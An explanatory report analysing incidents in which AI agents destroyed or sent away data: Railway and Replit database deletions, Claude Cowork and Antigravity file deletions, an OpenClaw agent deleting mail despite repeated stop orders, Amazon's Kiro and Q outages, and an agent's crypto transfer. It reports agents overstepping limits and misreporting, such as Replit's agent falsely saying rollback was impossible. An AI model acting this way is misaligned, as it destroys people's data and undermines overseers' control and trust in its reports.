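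PocketOS and Railway could each have prevented or reduced the loss. PocketOS left a powerful token where an agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway, and Crane wrote little about either in the post. Railway gave tokens broad permissions, allowed instant deletion, and then took two days to retrieve a copy it already had. Its later changes suggest it found Crane's complaint about deletion reasonable. As of late April, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

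#### The backups that Railway said it did not have

Both sides agree that Railway restored the data, and Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS got all of it back. Railway used what Abdelwahab calls disaster backups, which it keeps offsite in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data center, whether or not a customer has turned on ordinary backups. The API call had also deleted the records of PocketOS's ordinary backups, so they appeared unavailable in the dashboard.

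Railway had given earlier customers a different answer. In about March 2026, a Railway employee told grygoriiperkhun9075 (2026), in *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing*, that the company did not keep automatic snapshots or backups of volumes. Another customer, davidmreed, lost a volume when a Terraform import went wrong and was told on Railway's forum, in *Volume deleted via bad Terraform apply*, that Railway could not recover volumes that users had deleted, including through Terraform.

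Support staff may not have known about the disaster backups, or may have meant only that customers could not use them. Railway may also have made an unusual effort for PocketOS because of the publicity. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by 30 April, according to Leib. Whatever the reason, a Railway customer in early 2026 could not have counted on getting a deleted volume back.

In May, docrocket-mad reported in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that a business's bookings and financial records had been lost to a database command that deletes a whole group of tables. Citing the PocketOS case, the customer asked Railway to check its disaster backups. The reply on the forum was that those safeguards cover the deletion of a volume, whereas here the volume was intact and only the data inside it was gone. The customer accepted the distinction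 but commented that Railway's post on PocketOS had arguably implied more protection than customers had.

#### What Railway changed

Railway's main change was to extend its 48-hour delay on deleting volumes to the API. The delay, introduced in August 2025 in Railway's *Changelog #0252* (2025), already let customers restore a deleted volume with one click in the dashboard. *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced the extension and gave the agent's deletion of a production database as the reason. Railway now also delays deleting a volume's backups.

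The delay seems hard to get around. In August 2026, a customer wanted to delete a volume immediately, but Railway's support bot said that nobody could shorten the 48-hour delay (*Detached volume cannot be deleted*, 2026). An agent that repeats the `volumeDelete` call today would still take the database offline, but the owner would have two days to notice and reverse the deletion.

Crane had asked instead for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Abdelwahab does not offer one in the post. Requiring a text message would break any automated deployment script that deletes things, but such scripts still work with a delay.

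Soft delete still doesn't protect a volume from being wiped, which empties it but leaves it in place. When muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, asked for help after replacing a production volume in May, the reply was that a deleted volume could be restored within 48 hours but a wiped one could not. Soft delete also doesn't help someone who deletes tables inside a database, as docrocket-mad did. Railway's list of releases shows that on 15 May it added a feature meant for this kind of accident, point-in-time recovery for Postgres, a common type of database. It returns a database to its state at a chosen moment.

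Railway also promoted Guardrails, a product that lets an administrator disable certain actions for other team members. At the time of Abdelwahab's post it had only two policies, both about exposing services to the public internet, so it would not have blocked the deletion. Railway's newer connection for AI tools looks more relevant because it gives an agent short-lived access to projects the user selects, without leaving a token on disk for the agent to find.

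### SaaStr and Replit, July 2025

Replit runs a website where people build and host applications by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app there. The agent then deleted the app's production database, which by SaaStr's count held 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

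Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. The agent's instruction file prohibited further changes without explicit permission, and SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters. These were all text for the model to read, and Replit's software did not block commands during the freeze. SaaStr writes that Replit's architecture made a freeze impossible to enforce.

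The app also had only one database. Lemkin had assumed that the test version was separate from the one with real data, but the agent's development work ran directly on the live records. Developers can safely clear or rebuild a test database many times a day, but doing so here would erase the real data.

According to Analytics India Magazine, the agent said it had seen an empty database and assumed that pushing its changes would be safe. It also wrote that it had "panicked". The first explanation is plausible, and would make this another case of an agent that was wrong about what it was about to change. The claim of panic explains little, and other details of the agent's confession are unreliable. For example, Fortune quotes it as confessing that it destroyed "months of work", but the app was nine days old.

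The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work because it had destroyed every version of the database. This error could have made the loss permanent, because Lemkin believed it at first. But Replit regularly saved checkpoints of each app, and its introductory documentation, quoted by The Stack, said that rolling back to a checkpoint also undid database changes. Lemkin posted about the deletion on 18 July, and Fortune reported on 23 July that he had recovered the data himself, so the recovery took at most about five days from his post, and possibly much less.

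SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal its actions. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page also mentions reports that the agent had produced fake data and invented test results. But SaaStr's own account offers a simpler explanation for the claim about rollback. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may have made up an answer it could not look up. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the answer. The false statement wasted his time and worried him, but he would have lost the data only if he had accepted it.

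Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025). Unlike Railway, Replit supplied both the agent and the database, so it had no other vendor to blame. SaaStr accepted a small part of the responsibility because it had never checked whether the databases were separate.

According to SaaStr, Masad announced several changes within 72 hours of the problems. Replit would give each app separate development and production databases, make it easier to restore earlier versions, and let the agent consult the company's documentation. It would also add a planning mode where users can discuss ideas without the agent changing anything. SaaStr welcomed all of these changes but doubted that the planning mode was an enforceable code freeze, since it protects the app only while the user stays in that mode.

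Separating the development and production databases was the most important change. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes it as a beta release, but it has since become a firm restriction. According to Replit's documentation, the agent can edit the development database but not the production one. It reads live data from a read-only copy.

The agent can still affect production indirectly. If it deletes a column or table from the development database, Replit applies the same deletion to production when the user next publishes the app. Replit first warns about changes that could remove data, offers a trial run on a copy of the production database, and waits for the user to approve. The agent can therefore no longer delete live data in the middle of a session, as it deleted Lemkin's, but a user who approves the changes without reading the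 warning could still lose data.

Replit also changed how recovery works. A rollback now leaves the database unchanged unless the user chooses to include it, and even then it restores only the development database. Restoring production data to an earlier point is a separate procedure, so someone who only wants to undo a bad code change doesn't also discard recent customer data. If a user deletes an entire production database, Replit keeps it for seven days, during which its support staff can restore it.

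In the Replit forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user who understood the reasons for separate databases still found them annoying during rapid development and asked how to return to the old setup. One reply suggested connecting the live app to the development database, which would give the agent access to real data again. Another user recommended having the agent write a script to copy development data into production, and reported that this worked.

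## Personal files and mail deleted by assistants

Agents also work on people's own documents, photographs and mail, usually to do chores that few people would consider dangerous, such as sorting a desktop or correcting page numbers. To reorganize a folder, an agent typically creates new folders, copies files into them and deletes what is left over. To edit a file, it replaces the old version. If it is wrong about what a folder contains or whether a file was copied successfully, it may destroy the only copy.

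### The iCloud placeholders

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. Users give it access to folders on their computers, where it can read, change and delete files. In issue 32637 on Claude Code's GitHub page, a user reported that Cowork had destroyed documents stored in iCloud while reorganizing them.

To save space on a Mac, iCloud can remove a document's contents from the disk and keep them only on Apple's servers. It leaves a placeholder behind, so the document still appears in its folder, and the Mac normally downloads the contents when someone opens the document. The Eclectic Light Company's *macOS Sonoma has changed iCloud Drive radically* (2023) explains that a placeholder keeps the file's attributes but none of its data. Since Sonoma, macOS has nevertheless listed the placeholder at the full document's size.

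In the Cowork case, the placeholders apparently looked empty. The issue's title, as cited by Wang and colleagues, mentions "cp + rm -rf on 0-byte stubs". The command `cp` copies files, and `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Cowork runs its commands in an isolated environment, which may have hidden the files' real sizes and kept the Mac from downloading their contents.

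Suppose that a folder called Taxes holds 40 documents, all of them stored only in the cloud, and that the agent wants to move them to a folder called Archive:

1. The agent copies the 40 files to Archive. Each copy has the right name and no contents.
2. It compares the folders. Both hold 40 files with the same names and sizes. It also calculates a checksum for each file, a short code derived from the contents, and every pair matches.
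3. It deletes Taxes.
4. iCloud treats this as the user's own deletion and removes the 40 documents from its servers too.

The comparison in step 2 succeeds because both files in each pair are empty, and all empty files have the same checksum, whatever the algorithm. It confirms only that the copy matches the placeholder on the disk, not the user's document. To catch the error, the agent would have to compare the copy with something other than the placeholder, such as the size listed on iCloud's website, or at least check that the 40 tax documents total more than zero bytes.

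iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days, so the owner should in principle be able to get the documents back. But Archive looks complete until someone opens a file in it, and for old tax documents that could easily take longer than 30 days.

People can make the same mistake without an agent. On a cloud storage forum, alissa914 reported in *MacOS bug on client* that when they moved an online-only file on a Mac, the program moved the empty placeholder and deleted the original. When Wang and colleagues recreated the Cowork deletion, several current models still repeated it.

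### A family's photographs

In February 2026, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Cowork to organize his wife's desktop. According to Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos*, he gave it permission to remove temporary Office files. It also deleted a folder with 15 years of photographs, including pictures of their children and of friends' weddings.

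Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* quotes Cowork's explanation from Davidov's screenshot. A script had run `rm -rf` on a folder that was assumed to be separate and empty but was actually the existing "photos" directory. This may have happened because Macs by default treat "Photos" and "photos" as the same name, so an agent cleaning up a supposedly new, empty "Photos" folder could delete the existing one. Asking for Davidov's permission did not protect the pictures, because he had agreed to the removal of temporary files and the script deleted something else.

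Davidov first looked in the Trash, but `rm` deletes files without putting them there. iCloud had already synced the deletion, and he had no backup in Time Machine, Apple's backup program. He then called Apple support and learned that iCloud Drive can restore files for 30 days after deletion, which is how he recovered the photographs.

NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports over 15,000 photographs, while Particle.news mentions tens of thousands of restored items, which may include other files. As far as is known, recovery took a support call and a large restore. Davidov had not known about the restore feature, so without the call he might have missed its 30-day window. He now advises people not to let Cowork "touch anything that is hard to repair".

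### A law professor's lecture notes

In early November 2026, William Baude, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in his old lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message from Claude admitting a mistake. Claude had deleted a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*.

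Baude recovered the files through Dropbox, which keeps a folder synchronized with a copy in the cloud. Govorit Moskva's *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго* reports that he got all of them back. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) attributes the recovery to Dropbox's version history, which keeps earlier versions of files on Dropbox's servers, outside Claude's reach. Synchronization alone would not have saved the notes, because Dropbox would normally have copied the deletion too.

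The recovery was probably quick, since Baude told the story as a public service announcement within about two days. He also knew about the loss as soon as he read the message. If Claude had deleted one lecture out of a year's worth without mentioning it, he might have found out only when he next needed to teach it.

### Deleting the wrong folder

In several cases, including Davidov's, an agent deleted a much larger or more valuable folder than intended. In late 2025, a user named Tassos was using Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent. The agent was supposed to clear a cache, which holds temporary files that a program can rebuild, but it erased a whole drive.

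Slashdot, a technology news site, reports that Tassos had switched on Turbo mode, in which Antigravity runs commands without asking. He could not restore the deleted files with the recovery program Recuva, but he already had most of them on another drive. Tassos accepted part of the blame but argued that Google shared it for designing a system with no guardrails against obviously dangerous commands.

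Another Antigravity user, Saw_Moe, lost a week of work. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Saw_Moe quotes the agent's admission that it had tried to delete one conflicting folder but deleted the directory containing the entire web application. The command was `rd /s /q`, the Windows counterpart of `rm -rf`, and it had been running for more than 16 minutes. Someone replying on Google's forum apologized and passed the case to an internal team, but this did not restore the code.

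In December 2025, Willison quoted Claude's diagnosis of how Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac: it had run `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are ordinary project folders, but `~/` is the user's entire home folder. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reported a similar error by a newer model, which had mistaken a home directory for a temporary backup.

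A case from September 2026 was harder to spot. InternetUA's *Я щось зламав* (2026) describes a developer who told Claude Code to copy some files, repair the copies and leave the originals alone. The test copy contained 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the developer's working files. When Claude Code cleaned up the test copy, it followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 working files, along with about 7,300 that it was meant to delete. According to Cross, the deletion took 103 seconds.

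The developer used Git, but the agent had deleted Git's stored copies too. The index survived, so Git could still list thousands of files by name but could not restore their contents. A Git repository on the same disk protects against a bad edit, but recovering from a deletion like this one requires a copy stored elsewhere.

### Overwriting files

An agent can also destroy files without running a delete command. In July 2025, a product manager who posts as anuraag2601 asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move a folder of programming experiments. According to his reconstruction, the agent tried to create the destination folder, failed, and continued as if it had succeeded.

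On Windows, moving a file to a folder that does not exist can rename the file instead. The first file therefore took the missing folder's name, and each later file took the same name and replaced the one before it, until only the last was left. Each command reported success. The agent later looked for the files and could not find them, and the user reported no recovery.

In *Claude deleted my file*, Rowe (2026) describes losing a PDF after he asked Claude to export a slide deck as a PDF in the same folder. The export replaced an existing PDF with the same name. Rowe had no Git history or backup, and the old file had never passed through the Trash, so he recovered nothing. He blames his own instruction for the loss.

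*Antigravity's Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a report on Google's forum, describes a one-line command meant to read each file, change the text and write it back. The command opened each file for writing first, which emptied about 54 files before it could read them. Antigravity's undo function did not restore them, but Git showed roughly 6,000 deleted lines, so it still had earlier versions to restore from.

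Antigravity had reported that the program built successfully, but that build came before the command ran and, as with the placeholders, the check had passed without testing what mattered.

### The mailbox and the missing instruction

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through a chat app. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected it to her main mailbox. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to.

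According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but OpenClaw began deleting mail from the real inbox without asking. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reports that it deleted more than 200 emails.

Yue, quoted by Willison, says that the larger inbox triggered compaction, which shortens an overlong conversation, and that her instruction was lost in the process. HackerNoon's *Your agent doesn't need to be malicious to ruin your day* says that the summary omitted her condition and that OpenClaw reverted to cleaning the inbox, which it treated as its main goal.

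The test gave no warning because the inbox was too small to reach the model's limit. Suppose the model can hold 200,000 tokens, the pieces of text that it processes, and each email takes up 500. A test inbox of 50 emails would use 25,000 tokens, so the instruction would stay in the prompt however often Yue repeated the test. A real inbox would reach the limit after about 400 emails, and the agent would then work from a summary, which it never had to do in the test.

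Yue's explanation fits the events, but she inferred it afterwards. She says in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from OpenClaw's files, but may have missed one. Such an instruction could have encouraged the agent to act once the condition was gone.

Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going when Yue told it to stop. According to Willison's description of her screenshot, at 6:00 p.m. she asked it what it was doing. A minute later she told it not to do that, and by 6:03 she had sent two more orders to stop. OpenClaw kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of mail to keep. Either the program held her messages back until it had finished, or the model received them and continued anyway.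 Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

Afterwards, the agent wrote the rule into a file, MEMORY.md. 3DTested's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* explains that the file's contents survive compaction. That makes the rule harder to lose, but the model can still fail to follow it.

The mail was probably recoverable. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page describes the event as an attempt to delete emails, and the commands in the screenshot search Gmail and move messages to its trash, where Gmail keeps them for 30 days. The agent archived some of the others, which removed them from the inbox but not from the account. It is unclear whether Yue restored everything or how long it took. She would have had to go through hundreds of messages to pick out the ones she wanted to keep.

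### Why individuals have fewer ways to recover

Several ordinary means of recovery failed in these cases because they cover only some kinds of loss.

| Means of recovery | What it can restore | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trash or Recycle Bin | Files deleted through the desktop | A shell command deletes or overwrites the file |
| Cloud retention period | Deleted files from a synchronized folder | The file was never in the cloud, or the period has ended |
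| Cloud version history | Earlier contents of a synchronized file | The service has discarded the old version |
| Git on the same disk | Versions that the user saved in Git | The command deletes Git's own data |
| The agent's undo function | Changes that the agent's program recorded | A shell command made the change |
| A second drive | Files as they were at the last backup | The drive is connected and the command reaches it |
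| Recovery software | Data still physically present on the disk | The disk has erased or reused the space |

Recovery software has also become less useful. On an old hard disk, a deleted file often stayed in place until new data overwrote it. On a modern solid-state drive, the operating system usually signals which blocks are free, and the drive may erase them soon afterwards.

Companies have some of these problems too, as the lost snapshots at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS showed, but they can usually pay someone to maintain backups, keep logs and test restores. At home, the owner of the files has to do all of this, and the agent often runs under the same account that controls the backup drive. *Claude Cowork*, a guidance page from Syracuse University's IT department, warns that users may not fully understand how much access they are giving Cowork.

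A company may also be able to reconstruct lost data from other people's records. PocketOS's customers, for example, could rebuild bookings from payment records and emails. But nobody else is likely to have a complete copy of a family's photographs, and a professor who loses lecture notes has to write them again.

Individuals have the advantage that consumer cloud services often keep deleted files by default, even for people who have never thought about backups. Davidov and Baude needed no technical skill to recover their files, whereas Railway's API deleted customers' volumes immediately until the PocketOS case. The people who permanently lost files had kept them only on their own disks. For a home user, syncing a folder to a service that retains deleted files may therefore matter more than knowing about computers.

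## The Amazon outages and the dispute over their cause

Nobody has reported permanent data loss from Amazon's outages of late 2025 and early 2026, but their cause is disputed. Grigorev blamed himself for the DataTalks.Club deletion, and PocketOS and Railway were separate companies that could blame each other. Amazon, by contrast, made the AI tools, ran the systems and employed the engineers itself. It also sells the tools to customers, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame the tools.

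News reports often run three separate events together.

| Date | What failed | Reported effect | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | AWS Cost Explorer in mainland China | A 13-hour interruption | The coding agent Kiro deleted and recreated an environment |
| 2 March 2026 | Delivery times on Amazon's retail site | About 120,000 lost orders and 1.6 million website errors | An internal review named the assistant Q as a primary contributor |
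| 5 March 2026 | Checkout, prices and account pages on the retail site | 6.3 million lost orders | None known |

### The Kiro outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers what they are spending, had been down for 13 hours in mid-December. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let the AI agent Kiro make changes to the system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the resources the service ran on.

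Rebuilding from scratch is a common way to repair a test system, and it can be quicker than looking for the fault. But in production, customers have no service until the rebuild finishes. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, writes that Kiro made the replacement through CloudFormation, AWS's counterpart to Terraform, but gives no source for this. If Quinn is right, this was much like running `terraform destroy` and then `terraform apply`.

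It is unclear why recovery took 13 hours. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it. Engineers may have spent most of the time waiting for the rebuild, or they may first have had to work out what the agent had done.

Amazon responded to the Financial Times in a public statement around 20 February. It called the interruption brief, but gave no duration of its own, and said that it had affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Quinn objects that Cost Explorer was down for all of mainland China, which AWS runs as a separate partition. An AWS spokesperson told TechRadar that the outage affected one of the two regions there. These descriptions could both be accurate if one region hosts Cost Explorer for the two.

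Whatever the cause, the outage was small. Customers' servers and databases kept running, and customers lost only the ability to view their costs. By comparison, a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, and Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

The Financial Times' sources said that Kiro had the same permissions as human workers, but that its changes did not get the approval that a person's changes usually would. The AWS spokesperson told TechRadar that by default Kiro asks for authorization before any action. Unless that safeguard malfunctioned, somebody either approved the deletion of the environment or had earlier configured Kiro to act without asking, and Amazon has not made clear which. Approving the deletion would have been an engineer's bad decision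 about a single action, whereas turning off the prompts would have left that decision to the agent.

The Financial Times reported a second incident, which Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* links to a different tool, Amazon Q Developer. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes a senior AWS employee who had seen "at least two production outages" and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

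Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but an AWS spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon. The company therefore disputed which of its divisions had the incident, but accepted that there had been one. Too little is known about the incident to say what the tool did.

### The retail outages of March 2026

On Monday 2 March, Amazon's retail site showed customers wrong delivery times. Business Insider reported from internal documents that this led to about 120,000 lost orders and 1.6 million website errors, and that Amazon concluded in its own review that Q, its AI assistant, was a primary contributor.

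A much larger outage followed on Thursday. For nearly six hours, customers could not complete purchases, check their account details or see prices. More than 22,000 people reported problems to the outage tracker Downdetector, according to Fortune (2026). Business Insider put the loss at 6.3 million orders and traced the outage to a configuration change made outside the formal approval process. Amazon publicly attributed the outage at the time to "a software code deployment". Both descriptions may refer to the same change, since companies often release configuration changes in much the same way as code.

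A figure for lost orders is presumably an estimate, made by comparing the number of orders Amazon received with the number it would normally expect. Some customers probably bought the same things later, so the lost sales may have been smaller than estimated.

There is no good evidence that AI played a part on 5 March. Amazon acknowledged in a second public statement, on 11 March, that one of the retail incidents involved an AI tool. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon did not date this incident, but it was probably the one on 2 March, given the internal review's finding about Q. If so, and if only one incident involved AI, the 5 March outage did not. That outage was reportedly caused by a change that bypassed approval, which could have happened without AI.

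On these figures, the incident linked to AI accounts for less than 2% of the 6.42 million orders lost on the two days. The coverage could easily give readers the opposite impression. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the six-hour outage under a headline that blames a crash of the retail site on the wiki advice. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* likewise discusses the six-hour outage, then the wiki advice, then the lost orders, without separating the two days.

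Roytburg and Wharton both quote Amazon as attributing the advice to an "agent", but the company's statement now reads "an AI tool". Amazon may have edited the wording after publication. Either way, the tool reportedly advised an engineer, who then acted, whereas Kiro reportedly changed the system directly.

### The internal documents and Amazon's denial

On Tuesday 10 March, Amazon's retail engineers met to discuss the outages. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes the meeting's briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius". The contributing factors listed in the note included "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not fully established safeguards. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, told staff in an email that the site's availability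 "has not been good recently".

Somebody removed the reference to AI from the note before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions, according to Roytburg, and CNBC also reported the deletion, according to Fortune (2026). A manager may have found that the incidents did not support the claim, or may have wanted to keep an embarrassing claim out of a widely read document. The first version is still evidence of what somebody inside the company believed, but it is not a finding from an investigation.

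Amazon's statement contradicts the note less than it seems to. The note was about a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's detailed denial concerned outages "over the course of a week". Amazon also denied that any of the incidents involved AI-written code, but a change can be AI-assisted without containing any, as when an engineer asks an assistant what to do and then makes the change by hand. The wiki incident involved AI assistance but no AI-written code, so Amazon's denial about code could be accurate and the note could still be right about AI assistance.

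Like the public collections of incidents, the note gives no failure rate, and use of AI was probably growing, since Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week. If AI assisted with 60% of all changes and 60% of outages followed an AI-assisted change, the assisted changes would be as risky as the others, however many outages there were. If 90% of outages followed an assisted change, each assisted change would be six times as likely to cause one as an unassisted change. Amazon presumably has the data to make this comparison, but neither the reported parts of the note nor Amazon's public statements include it.

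Job cuts are another possible explanation. Amazon eliminated 16,000 corporate roles in January 2026, after about 14,000 the previous October. Several engineers told the Financial Times that because of the cuts, their units had to deal with more daily "Sev2" incidents, which need a rapid response to prevent an outage. Amazon disputes that the cuts led to more outages. The cuts and the push to use AI happened at about the same time, so a rise in incidents alone cannot show which was responsible.

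### What "user error" would have to mean

Amazon blames the Kiro case on a misconfigured role. In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened "with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is true of the permissions, since a narrower role would have stopped either Kiro or an engineer.

But the argument shows only that a person could have deleted the environment, and how likely a person was to do so also matters. If engineers with this role chose to delete a production environment in one of every 1,000 repairs, and an agent did so in one of every 50, giving the work to the agent would make the outage twenty times as likely, even though the role was equally misconfigured in both cases. These numbers are invented, and Amazon has published no real ones.

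"User error" would rule out Kiro as a cause if a person had chosen the deletion and the agent had only carried it out, or if an engineer given the same task and role would also have deleted the environment. The Financial Times' sources contradict the first possibility, since they said that the agent chose the method. Amazon did not say in its statement who chose it, and it has offered no evidence for the second possibility.

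On the public evidence, the outage had at least two causes. A role with narrower permissions would have prevented it, and so would a different choice by the agent. An engineer's review before the deletion might also have prevented it. Choosing one of these as *the* cause is mostly a judgement about responsibility, and Amazon has a reasonable case. Its engineers decided what Kiro could do, and a company can correct a role in minutes, much faster than it can correct a model's judgement. Even the senior employee quoted by the newspaper said the engineers had "let the AI resolve an issue without intervention", and faulted them for it.

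The agent's choice still matters. If Amazon files every such event under user error, nobody will be able to tell from its records whether agents make destructive choices more often than people do, or whether a new model is worse than the last. But the sources' account does not prove that Kiro malfunctioned. If the engineers told it to fix the environment by any means, deletion may have been within its instructions. Amazon has not published the session log, which would show what the engineers asked for and what they saw before the agent acted.

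Amazon's claim about the wiki incident is harder to defend. The company said the cause was "unrelated to AI", even though the engineer followed advice from an AI tool. The claim holds only if the engineer would have made the same mistake without the tool. That is possible, since the outdated page could have misled someone who read it directly. But the tool inferred its advice from the page, which may not have stated it explicitly, and an engineer who opened the page might have noticed how old it was.

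Amazon also said that its systems had allowed a user's error "to have broader impact than it should have". This helps explain why one team's mistake affected so many customers, but not why the team made it. The internal review described Q as a primary contributor, which fits Amazon's own account of the wiki much better than its conclusion that AI played no part.

Quinn, who writes a newsletter about AWS, complains that Amazon credits AI when the work goes well and blames its engineers when it doesn't. He worries about how the company responded to its outages, though he does not think the outages were unusual or that AI coding tools are uniquely dangerous. He could not recall AWS ever publishing a demand for a correction over an ordinary outage, yet Amazon published two within three weeks once the reports mentioned AI.

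### The 90-day programme

After the Kiro outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production. Business Insider reported that after the March outages, the retail side introduced a 90-day safety programme covering about 335 critical systems, with two people reviewing changes. According to CNBC, as cited by Roytburg, Treadwell called this kind of measure "controlled friction" and intended it for the most critical parts of the retail site.

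Amazon and the Financial Times disagree on whether the new rules singled out AI. The newspaper, citing the briefing note, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. Both could be right if Amazon dropped the sign-off rule before it took effect, or if the final rule applied to every change on a critical system, whether or not the engineer used AI.

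A rule covering all changes would make more sense than one covering only AI-assisted changes, which would not have applied to the configuration change on 5 March. Amazon lost about fifty times as many orders from that change as from the incident involving Q. The change also bypassed an existing approval process. Adding a second reviewer helps only if the release software blocks unreviewed changes.

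Reviewers can also become careless. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers human approval of AI actions a broken model because people are inconsistent. This agrees with Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts, in which most testers approved a plainly dangerous command. A colleague reviewing a change to a critical system is more likely to be careful, because they didn't write the change, have less reason to want it finished, and may see only a few each day. But if AI tools multiply the number of changes, there will be more to review, and Quinn points out that Amazon has been laying off the people who would have to do it.

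If the programme began around the time of the meeting on 10 March, its 90 days ended in early June. Amazon does not appear to have published any results, such as how many harmful changes the reviewers caught, how much the reviews slowed ordinary work, or whether the two-person rule outlasted the programme. Without such results, outsiders can't tell whether the programme made the site more reliable.

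The briefing note in March had described safeguards for new uses of AI as not yet fully established. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo published in October 2026, shows that good practice with AI was still unsettled. It discusses a revised description of the software engineer's job, in which Amazon's most senior engineers chose not to define good practice with AI because they expected any definition to look outdated within a year.

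The memo also acknowledges that measures such as token usage and adoption of AI tools are "deeply flawed", and could raise costs and complexity if managers turn them into targets. Amazon had set such a target, for weekly use, before the outages. But the memo says the measures correlate well with the results that matter, and urges engineers who do not yet use AI in their daily work to start as soon as possible.

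## Payments, disclosures and intrusions that a backup cannot undo

A backup can only replace something that is missing. If an agent sends money to a stranger, publishes a secret or enters another organization's computers, the owner's own data may all still be in place, and restoring a backup would achieve nothing. Staff instead have to cut off the agent's access, replace any credentials that somebody may have copied, investigate what the agent did and notify the people affected, who may ask for compensation.

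None of this can start until somebody notices the problem, and intrusions are easy to miss. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each took months to discover some of what their own agents had done to outside systems.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026, Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet. According to ForkLog, the wallet held $50,000 in SOL, the Solana network's currency, and the agent's task was to turn this into $1 million. Strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR, after the agent, and its wallet received about 5% of the supply as a gift.

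A user on X called Treasure David asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $300, to pay for medical treatment. It sent him its entire holding of 52.4 million LOBSTAR. DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* reports the explanation given by Pash, who ran the agent: a session reset had wiped its memory of what it owned, so it treated its whole stock as tokens it had just bought. Presumably the plan was to buy a small amount and send him that. Other observers suspected a misplaced decimal point, but Pash was better placed to know.

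DEXTools and ForkLog valued the tokens at about $250,000, while OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000. The reports agree on the number of tokens, so the difference must come from the price, which is about 0.48 cents per token for the lower figure and 0.84 cents for the higher one. According to crypto.jobs' *OpenAI Developer's AI Agent Transfers Memecoin Holdings in Unintended Transaction* (2026), the tokens rose to over $400,000 after the transfer, so the lower figure is probably their value when the agent sent them and the higher one their value a day or two later.

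Neither figure is what Pash lost in cash. He had paid nothing for the tokens, and the transfer did not include the SOL he had put in. He also could not easily have sold the tokens for $250,000, since selling 5% of a new token's supply would probably have pushed its price down. The recipient raised about $40,000 by selling some of them, according to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026).

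The transfer was public immediately and in the news by 22 February, at most two days after Pash had set up the wallet. Noticing it quickly didn't help, because only the recipient could have returned the tokens, whereas a bank can sometimes recall a payment. The main follow-up work seems to have been a short retrospective that Pash posted on 23 February.

### Screenshots in public repositories

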